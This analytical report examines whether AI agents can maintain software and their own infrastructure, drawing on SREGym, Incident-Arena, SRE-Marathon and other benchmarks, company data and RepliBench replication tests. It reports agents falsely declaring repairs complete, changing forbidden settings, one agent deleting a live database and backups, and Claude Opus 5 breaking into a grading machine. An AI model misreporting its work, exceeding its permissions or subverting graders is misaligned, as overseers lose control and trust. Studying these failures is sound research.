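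A direct experiment would start with programs that an agent has extended many times and that still pass all their tests. Engineers would reorganise a copy of each program without changing what it does, and the agent would attempt the same further tasks on both versions. If it did equally well on both, the erosion would be largely harmless to agents. If it did better on the reorganised version, an agent running for months would need to spend some of its time cleaning up the code, even when nothing was broken.

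### Short sequences with supplied instructions

None of these benchmarks comes close to months of maintenance on a large system.

| Benchmark | Starting code | Length of a sequence | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | 68 Python projects | Up to 20 rounds | An agent writes them from a list of failing tests |
| SWE-Milestone | 7 projects in five languages | 9 to 23 milestones | AI-written specifications that people checked |
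| SWE-Chain | 9 Python packages | 10 to 17 releases | AI-written specifications based on release notes and code changes |
| SWE-Maintain | 50 Python projects | 3 tasks | Developers' descriptions of their changes, which people checked |
| SlopCodeBench | None | 3 to 8 checkpoints | Specifications that the researchers wrote |

SWE-Maintain gives the clearest evidence on causes but has the shortest task sequences. Half of its projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, so an agent can read the whole program before changing anything. In a million-line system, an agent would much more easily miss other code that depends on a change. Pan and colleagues think the negative effect may increase over longer sequences, as its growth between the second and third tasks suggests.

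Their two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are mid-priced rather than the strongest available. A better model would get more of the first tasks right, so if the disadvantage comes from failures left behind by those tasks, it should shrink as models improve. The steady gains from one model to the next on SWE-CI fit that prediction, but the near-absence of progress on SlopCodeBench does not. SWE-Milestone's published scores can't be used to test it, because the newest models in them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex, date from early 2026.

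In all of these benchmarks, something outside the agent establishes that the code needs changing. SWE-CI gives agents the most freedom because its architect agent chooses which requirements come next, but that agent chooses from a complete list of what is missing. None of the benchmarks requires an agent to notice that a feature has quietly stopped working or to decide that a requested change is a bad idea.

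The benchmarks also leave out many changes to the software a project depends on. Chen and colleagues used only periods when a project's dependencies stayed the same, and Pan and colleagues left out commits that only updated them. This makes the tests repeatable but excludes much adaptive maintenance. A fault like the ticket company's, which came from a library update, could not arise in SWE-CI.

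## Can agents find faults in a running service, repair them and redeploy?

The best agents can now repair a single incident in a live test service more than half the time. When dozens of faults arrive within an hour, agents repair almost none of them, although the main test used cheap models and gave them very little time. Many repairs also fail to last, or change things the agent was supposed to leave alone.

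### What a running service adds

An agent passes a live-operations test by getting a service working again for its users, whereas a repository test ends when a patch passes or fails. Researchers run a real application, send it traffic from simulated customers and then break something. The agent has to work from what an on-call engineer would see: alerts, logs (messages that programs write as they run), measurements such as response times, and traces, which follow one request from program to program. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the job of keeping such a service available.

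The applications in these tests consist of many small programs, called services, that depend on one another. They usually run on Kubernetes, software that starts programs across a group of machines and restarts them if they crash. A fault in one service often shows up first in another, as when the ticket company's payments dropped although nothing was wrong with the payment code.

A repair can also do harm. On a live service the agent may have permission to restart programs, change settings or delete data, and a careless restart can cut off customers mid-purchase. The grader therefore has to check whether the agent fixed the defect without doing damage, as well as whether the alert has stopped. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that kept restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

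### One incident at a time

SREGym has 90 problems, with causes ranging from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to restore the service, which engineers call mitigation. A language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the failure began. Its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program judges the mitigation by checking that the fault is gone and the system has recovered.

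Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest diagnosis rate, at 72.6%. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, had the highest mitigation rate, at 78.5%, with the same model. Claude Code also had the highest rate of correct diagnosis and successful mitigation in the same run, at 60.7%.

Those figures come from systems without background disturbances. Clark and colleagues also ran the problems with harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashed briefly and recovered by itself. Every agent then diagnosed fewer problems correctly. Claude Code's combined rate fell to 53.7%, and Stratus's fell from 54.8% to 39.6%. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they noticed. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were already investigating.

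Agents still made successful repairs 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Some saw that the failure persisted and tried another explanation. Others recognized a symptom and applied a familiar remedy. An agent that fixes a failure without knowing its cause can do little to prevent the next one.

Results were much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Claude Code's combined rate was 60.8% on problems from older benchmarks and 28.2% on the new ones. The rate on the new problems rose to 48.7% with background disturbances, which is odd and suggests that figures from so few problems are rough. In one problem, a failing disk caused occasional errors when programs read files. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk. In another, services waited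 only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retried up to 30 times. A brief slowdown set off so many retries that the system stayed overloaded after the slowdown passed. In problems like this, agents usually found one of the two interacting causes, but never both.

An agent that maintains a system alone would have to recognise a failing disk itself, whereas a company's coding agent could leave that to the people who run the machines.

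### Repairs that have to last

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with stricter checks. Their 20 tasks use an open-source business system, an online shop and a Slack-like chat service that they built. Each agent has an hour, a minimal description of the problem and narrow permissions. Twelve tasks contain more than one fault. In one of them, staff cannot create new records and background jobs fail because the database permissions and the job queue settings are both broken.

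After the agent declares that it has finished, its repair has to pass two gates:

- The outcome gate measures the share of successful requests, response times and errors for three minutes under fresh traffic, and compares them with the healthy system.
- The safety gate restarts the affected service, or sets off the fault's trigger again, to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to.

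An agent that emptied an overflowing queue might restore normal speed, but it would fail the safety gate for throwing away the waiting jobs. Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted repair passes every task and that doing nothing fails them all.

The paper reports 3,000 trials with ten models at several levels of reasoning effort. Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 43% to 74%. The paper's best pass rate is 64.3% in the abstract, 65% in the conclusion and 60.0% in the results chart, but these differences hardly matter given such wide uncertainty.

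The choice of model made a large difference, since GPT-5.6 Terra passed only 28%. Among the eight models with the same five effort settings, extra reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues sorted the failures by what had gone wrong. One trial can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
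|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change | 448 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

These counts are approximate, because the failure analysis covers 1,948 failures and the pass rates imply 1,861.

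Agents often found the right repair but still failed. In 55% of trials the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. About half of the rest failed only the outcome gate, because the service hadn't recovered when the agent stopped or the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records that the agent didn't clear. Nearly all the others failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe these as agents undoing their own success, for example by moving a maintenance job to another unsafe time.

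Agents were poor at checking their work. On the tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 trials and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. In a separate experiment, a hidden process put the fault back about once a second. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a single test happened to succeed before the fault returned.

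Stopping early would matter less in continuous operation than it does in Incident-Arena's scoring. If the ticket company's agent went back to waiting too soon, the alert would go off again and the agent could resume work. But it would get no such prompt if it had left behind duplicate records that trigger no alert, or a repair that will disappear at the next restart.

### Sixty faults in an hour

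In SRE-Marathon, the agent runs an application for a nominal 90 minutes and is not told about the faults. Tian and colleagues inject about sixty faults during the first hour, at a rate that is four times as high at the end as at the start, and then watch for another half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with 10 or 11 at the peak. The three applications have between 11 and 41 services.

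Some of the faults arrive as new code through the application's release pipeline. One adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop starts to reject anything under a dollar. Since the agent can also roll back or release a patched version, SRE-Marathon covers every step of the maintenance loop.

A program starts the agent every two minutes as a fresh process, with the full history of alerts and a folder of its own notes. Each session can last at most 110 seconds. The score gives credit for progress on each fault:

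Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/F) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

The sum runs over all F faults. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent reported an incident that includes one of the fault's alerts, b is 1 if it named exactly the right service and faulty component, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault while it was still active. Otherwise each is 0. Because the terms multiply, a repair adds to the score only if the agent also reported the incident and located the fault. If the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, d is 1 and the score is halved.

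Suppose a run has four faults. The agent completes all three stages for the first, which earns 1, and only groups the alerts for the second, which earns 1/3. The other two earn nothing. Dividing the total of 4/3 by four gives a score of 33.3, or 16.7 if the agent also attempted something forbidden. An agent that grouped the alerts for every fault and located each one but repaired none would score 66.7, so an agent can score fairly high without repairing anything.

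Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Model | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired while active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
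| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

The runbook, which uses no language model, came second. It follows fixed rules, rolling back when errors rise, adding copies when a service is unavailable, and restarting in most other cases. The winner, Keep-agent, also leaves part of the job to rules. An ordinary alert-management program groups the alerts, and the model makes one plan per session for diagnosis and repair. ReAct, in which the model chooses every step, found far fewer causes.

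This ranking favours automation, but no method was good at repair. The highest rate was the runbook's 2.4%, and only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, three times in six runs. It's also unclear how much any method helped users. Customers had 11% more failed or slow requests with the runbook than with no intervention, and 8% fewer with the winning Keep-agent. But they also had 7% fewer with an agent that never changed anything in the system, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

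Most agents that acted found the right service but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults it never repaired. Two runs had the same kind of fault, a service set to start from a bad version. In one, Keep-agent's first remedy was to roll the service back, which it did within about three minutes, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code tried the rollback only after two settings changes and a patch that the access controls rejected. The benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect.

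### How much the low repair rate means

The time limits alone could explain much of the failure. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, which gave an agent between two and six sessions. Among the methods that repaired anything, the fastest had a median repair time of almost seven minutes. Even the runbook, which involves no reasoning, took more than nine. A four-minute fault was therefore almost impossible to repair in time. In Incident-Arena, where agents had an hour, the median time to the first correct action was 3.3 minutes, which is longer than an SRE-Marathon session.

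Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 under lighter conditions, in which every fault stayed until the end of the run unless the agent repaired it. The agent repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten. Its ability to group alerts changed much less, from 80% with five faults to 69.4% in the full test. The lighter runs also used different schedules and session intervals, so they don't isolate the effect of the load. They do show that the same agent and model could repair many faults when it had time.

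Tian and colleagues also didn't use the strongest models available. They chose models that kept each run below $8, reasoning that real operations teams have to process large numbers of alerts cheaply. Claude Code ran on other companies' models, without its usual command line. Incident-Arena's results suggest that a stronger model would do considerably better, at least on single incidents.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table, because each score rests on one run per application. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three different fault schedules for the same application. The gap of about eight points between Keep-agent and the runbook could easily be luck, although the comparison used the same schedule for every method. The low repair rate was more consistent, since ReAct repaired at most 5.1% of the faults in any of those runs.

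SRE-Marathon is too lenient in one respect, because it cleans up every fault the agent misses, whereas on a real service those faults would pile up. But few services have sixty faults in an hour, and Tian and colleagues say they meant to create pressure rather than imitate a typical day. No human engineers took the test, so it's unknown how many of the faults anyone could have repaired in time. The result is good evidence that cheap agents cannot cope with frequent, short-lived faults, but it is little evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would do with one fault a week and a whole night to repair it.

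### How agents compare with human administrators

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares human administrators with eight automated systems on 106 scenarios involving faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, while it handles active work. The humans repaired the fault safely in 93.4% of scenarios. The best automated system did so in 17.9%, and the average was 12.4%.

The human result shows that the tasks are possible. The automated systems diagnosed 32.7% of the faults correctly and achieved the required recovery in 19.6% of runs. More than a third of their successful repairs broke a safety rule. The rate of safe repairs fell from 19.6% on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones.

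These rates are far below SREGym's, and the strict safety rules are probably one reason. Mistakes in databases are also harder to undo, because a web service can usually restart from a clean copy, while lost customer records may be gone for good. Two of the eight systems used GPT-5.5, which is older than the best models in Incident-Arena, so the gap may have narrowed. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer test with 454 database cases, still reports "persistent performance limitations".

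### Agents that go beyond their orders

An agent can also harm a healthy part of the system while working on something else. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The agent's instruction had not put the live system off limits.

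To study such mistakes, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 routine operations tasks, such as restarting a service or silencing a known alert, and gave each one 32 wordings with the same correct action. Some wordings named the exact thing to change, while others used only a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several things. A program checked whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required.

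Across five combinations of model and scaffold, agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Vague targets worsened results the most. When the instruction named its target precisely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest wording. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

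Agents also exceeded their scope more often on two types of task. They did so in 59.8% of runs that involved deployment and traffic and 77.2% of those that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with less than 38% for every other type. Traffic and capacity settings affect many services at once, so a small misunderstanding has wider effects. A maintenance agent would have to change these settings regularly.

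These numbers may overstate the problem for current agents, because Ji and colleagues used small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and simulated some of the larger tools, such as Kubernetes. But Fu and colleagues also found unauthorised changes among the newest models' failures. In an early version of Incident-Arena that lacked proper instructions for submitting an answer, Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine and ran its own code there.

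Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification of its instructions in roughly 40% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. An agent maintaining a service alone has nobody to ask, and an alert is often vaguer than any of these instructions. The agent has to work out the target from the evidence, or recognise that it doesn't know enough to act safely.

Sometimes an agent should do nothing, because the alert is false or the problem has already passed. Few tests include such cases. Among the benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compared, only ORCA-bench fully grades agents on healthy systems, and the weakest model tested on it invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. ORCA-bench uses recorded data, so it can measure whether an agent raises a false alarm but not what the agent would have done to the healthy service.

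## What can agents do unaided in real software work?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished, without human help, a little under half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them. This is the most detailed public evidence of what agents do alone in ordinary work. Most of the larger numbers AI companies publish, such as the share of their code that AI writes, include work that people chose, steered or approved.

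### OpenAI's record of its own agents

In its November report, OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

Researchers' everyday requests don't come with hidden tests, so their success has to be judged afterwards. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI agent to do this, sorting tasks by how long a person would probably need and looking for evidence of how each one had turned out. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It has since updated its method, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

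Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks: 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range if unclear outcomes mostly come from vague, open-ended work, which agents tend to do badly.

The September figures also included tasks that succeeded with a person's help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

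The rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. This could have a large effect because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. If agents completed 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and each kind made up half of the total, the average would be 52%. If the easier kind grew to three-quarters of the total, the average would rise to 65.5% with no improvement in the agents. But OpenAI also said in September that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

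Three press reports show how results vary by kind of work: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows below are broad categories that probably overlap with others.

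| Kind of work | Tasks that agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The tasks in the top four rows mostly involve watching, explaining or reporting, while those in the bottom four require agents to build or start something that works. In the live-operations tests, agents were also much better at grouping alerts than at repairing faults. The 79% average for monitoring may overstate how well agents detect problems. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right, even if it misses the rare run that goes wrong. Agents scored lowest on the kind of software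 that an agent would need in order to keep itself running.

OpenAI's researchers also told the company that agents lacked research judgment and produced "AI slop", which needed close review before anyone built on it. TechRadar reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that needed substantial correction. Such mistakes do more harm when nobody reviews the work. The success rates may also be too high if the agent that judges outcomes accepts flawed work because it looks finished.

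### Very useful help that still needs a person

Agents can transform a team's work even if they can't do much of it alone. In September, OpenAI reported that staff found them excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers asked other teams for technical support.

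This is encouraging evidence about diagnosis, one of the harder steps in the maintenance loop, though OpenAI calls part of it anecdotal. The researcher with the broken experiment had already noticed the fault and could check whether the answer worked. The agents gave advice that a colleague would otherwise have given, which is less than taking over the system's maintenance.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI said in September that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had "helped improve" the software that serves its models to customers and so cut the cost of serving them by 20%. Yet agents finished only a quarter of their tasks in that area unaided. Both can be true because an engineer can try many of an agent's suggestions and keep only the ones that work.

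An agent can therefore meet a threshold based on usefulness while falling well short of one based on autonomy. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That suggests the mid-career assistant described in OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is no longer far-fetched, but researchers could have the same preference even if the model needed correcting every hour.

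Agents' running time is no better a measure of autonomy. By October, the average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, about 11 times as much as in May. As The Rundown AI notes, this measures activity and is weak evidence of the quality of the results.

Heavy use suggests that people now supervise agents less closely. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Nobody can follow 16 agents step by step, so much of the work must now happen unwatched, even though a person sets each task and collects the result.

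### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its main repositories in May. The Decoder's article on the same report, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure in its headline. Google's figure is 75% of new code.

These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, and writing code is only one part of the job. Suppose a programmer at the ticket company notices the failed orders, traces them to the date library and asks an agent for a patch. She reads the patch, runs the tests, releases the new version and watches the orders recover. AI wrote 100% of the code in that repair, but the programmer did every other step of the maintenance loop.

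The share of merged code can also understate autonomy. An agent that handled a month of incidents by rolling back releases and correcting settings might write almost no code, even though it kept the service running without help. The share also includes code that someone later had to repair or remove.

The volume of code is a similarly flawed measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says the real productivity gain is unclear. An agent that writes verbose code, as agents did in SlopCodeBench, will raise the total without achieving more.

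In a more impressive case, agents ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port covered 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day. That is far more than one person could read carefully, so the engineer presumably relied on automated checks for most of it. The port shows that one person can direct a very large amount of agent work if there is a good way to check the results.

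A port suits unaided agents unusually well because the new version should do what the old one did, so they can settle most questions about what is correct by checking the existing program. The agents porting Bun did not have to work out what its users wanted, and a person had already decided that the port was worth doing. A maintainer often has no such reference. When the ticket company's library changed, the new library no longer allowed the old behaviour, so someone had to decide what a date without a time zone should mean.

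### Leading a task and doing it alone

By another measure, which is closer to autonomy, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate gives longer tasks more weight, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself. Infobae reports that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

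One of Anthropic's examples is close to a maintenance task. Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that each pass their results to the next), fixed it and tested the fix. It then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

The question at the end may reflect a rule rather than a limit on what Claude can do. If engineers approved 999 of every 1,000 such fixes unchanged, their approval would be close to a formality, and Claude would already be doing most of the job. If they rejected one in five, they would be preventing many bad releases. Companies that use agents this way could count how often reviewers reject or change a fix, which would measure autonomy much better than the share of code or the share of tasks led.

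METR's investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found that a speed-up in the company's model improvement came "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions", according to extracts published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. They also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

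Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, similarly said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company can apparently double its pace while people remain essential at the critical stages, so fast progress is poor evidence that its agents work alone.

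Staff impressions are an even weaker guide. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If that were true of every part of the work, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Either the estimates are too high or the work that AI doesn't speed up is now limiting overall progress.

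Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The public version therefore reveals little about what the signs of growing autonomy were, or whether any of them involved maintaining running systems.

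### Do workplace figures refute the forecasts?

Naam argues from workplace data that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure is based on a chart that was released with the company's Gemini Argon model and covers only one period. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

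Naam compares these figures with predictions based on the benchmarks. In METR's tests, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Extending that pattern to current models gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

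METR expected part of this gap, because the people it times are new to each task and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours could take one hour for an OpenAI engineer who works on that system every day. If the full factor of ten applied, Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Naam replies that the gap is still well beyond tenfold, but the unexplained part is much smaller than his headline numbers.

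His comparison also relies on a predicted horizon. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The models in use by October were stronger, so the fair ratio is probably higher.

The choice of success rate may explain much of the disagreement about the trend. METR's formula gives a rough horizon for OpenAI's workplace tasks if those in the two groups typically took about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes (the geometric midpoints of their ranges).

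| OpenAI's workplace tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Success on long tasks rose sharply, but the curve also became flatter, so predicted success on short tasks changed little. The 80% figures are particularly uncertain because the calculation has only two points for each month and extends the curve well below two hours, but they agree with Naam's finding that growth at that level was slow. If the pattern is real, how fast agents appear to be improving depends heavily on which horizon is used.

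Naam argues convincingly that a benchmark horizon of a working week does not mean an agent can do a week of dependable work in a company. His argument that progress is not rapid is weaker, because the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, though part of that gain may have come from better delegation. Some failures on short tasks may also have little to do with ability, because a researcher may give an agent a careless two-line request and expect to correct it later.

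The slow growth at 80% is the more worrying result for autonomous maintenance, because maintenance probably consists mostly of short repairs. An agent that solved more of the very hard problems would cope better with an occasional disaster but would still fail regularly at routine work. Failures caused by vague requests would still matter, since alerts are often vague too.

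## What changes when the software is the agent's own infrastructure?

An agent that maintains the programs and machines it runs on can disable itself with one bad repair. It can try again after breaking the ticket company's website, but not after breaking the server that runs its own model. Researchers have tested agents on several parts of this infrastructure, but usually one part at a time or for a few hours. There appears to be no public test in which an agent had to keep all of it working for months.

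### What an agent runs on

An agent that ran everything itself, without its developer's engineers, would depend on eight components.

| Component | Upkeep | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keep an intact copy and check the files for damage | Train any replacement model |
| Inference server | Update the serving program and the drivers and libraries it needs; restart it after crashes | Most of the skilled engineering |
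| Scaffold | Fix bugs and adapt it when tools or models change | Write and release most new versions |
| Memory store (the agent's saved notes and records) | Back it up, remove old entries and correct false ones | Notice errors that the agent can't see |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and certificates) | Renew them before they expire and replace any that leak | Pass identity checks and recover locked accounts |
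| Network | Keep addresses, domain names and access rules working | Repair lines and deal with providers |
| Hardware | Replace failing disks, processors and power supplies | All the physical work |
| A way to pay | Keep enough money in a working account | Open the account and usually fill it |

The weights need the least maintenance because they don't change in use. The inference server probably takes the most skill to maintain, and OpenAI's agents finished only a quarter of their tasks in that area without help.

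An agent can avoid most hardware work by renting machines, since the cloud company's staff replace broken parts. It still has to notice that a machine is failing and move to another. In SREGym, two of the best agents never suggested examining a failing disk. Renting also makes the agent more dependent on its credentials and money. If its payment card expires and it misses the warning, the cloud company may switch off a machine even though all the software on it is working.

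How much of the last column matters depends on whether the agent has an owner. A company can open an account and pass the identity check once, and its agent may then need no help with either for years. An agent without an owner would have to do both itself.

### When the repairer is also what breaks

In ordinary maintenance, the agent is separate from the broken system. When an agent maintains its own infrastructure, a fault can disable the agent itself. If the inference server stops, the model produces no output, so the agent can't read the error message or try a fix. A supervising program can restart the server, but that only helps with faults that a restart fixes. The agent can repair only faults that leave enough of it running, which rules out some simple ones. A full disk, which an engineer could clear in two minutes, might stop the agent permanently.

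The monitor can also fail along with the system it monitors. If the program that sends alerts runs on the agent's own machine and that machine loses its network connection, no alert arrives, just as when nothing is wrong. Engineers get around this by having the system send a signal, called a heartbeat, every minute or so to a monitor elsewhere, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. But somebody has to respond, and if the agent is the only one on duty, the alarm goes to the same agent that has failed.

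The harm from a bad change to the scaffold or memory store is harder to notice, because the change impairs the agent's later judgment. For example, an agent might silence a payment alert during a false alarm and write in its notes that the alert is unreliable. If payments really do fail three months later, the agent could read the note and ignore the alert. Regular reviews of the notes might help, but the agent would carry them out with the same scaffold and the rest of the same notes. In SWE-Maintain, an agent misread how a library handled text and then copied its mistake into the next piece of code.

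An agent has an advantage over a human engineer here because an operator can restore its scaffold and memory to an earlier version, which nobody can do for a misinformed person. However, something outside the damaged agent has to decide when to restore it.

### A faulty update, with and without a standby

Take an agent that runs an openly available model on a single rented machine. A security update comes out for the program that serves the model. The agent reads the release notes, installs the update and restarts the server. The new version needs a newer graphics driver than the machine has, so it can't load the model's weights.

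The supervising program keeps restarting the server, which fails the same way each time. The previous version is still on the disk, and one command would restore it, but the model that would have issued the command isn't running. The agent stays down until a person steps in. Before every update, a careful agent would set up a simple rule to restore the previous version if the server doesn't answer within ten minutes.

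That rule would miss a subtler fault. If the new version loads the weights but drops the beginning of very long inputs, the server still answers promptly. The agent then misses the start of long logs, where the cause of a failure often appears. It gets worse at diagnosis, with no sign that the update is the reason.

An independent standby copy would change both outcomes. The standby runs on another company's machine, with the old version of the serving program and its own copy of the notes. The update could then go like this:

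1. The standby records the main server's answers to a fixed set of questions, some of them with very long inputs.
2. It takes over the agent's duties and updates the main server.
3. It puts the same questions to the updated server and compares the answers.
4. If the server is silent or its answers are clearly worse, the standby restores the old version.
5. Otherwise it hands the duties back, and receives the update itself some days later.

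The standby would catch the driver problem immediately. It would also catch the missing text if one of the questions was long enough.

Running a standby copy only works if the two copies don't share a weakness. If both install updates automatically on the same night, a bad update takes both down, and a shared payment card or password could do the same. A standby also roughly doubles the hosting bill. When the two copies disagree, a faulty one may "repair" a healthy one. Allowing only the standby to make changes during an update reduces that risk, and a third copy would make a majority vote possible.

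Building a standby without help takes nearly the same ability that tests of self-replication measure.

### Can an agent set up a copy of itself?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI's *RepliBench* tests these abilities separately through 20 groups of tasks in a closed environment, with simulated outside services where possible. Of the seven models AISI first tested, the best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance on nine groups.

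Succeeding once in ten attempts is a low standard for maintenance. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That standard makes sense if the worry is that an agent might replicate even once, but an agent updating its own server may get only one attempt.

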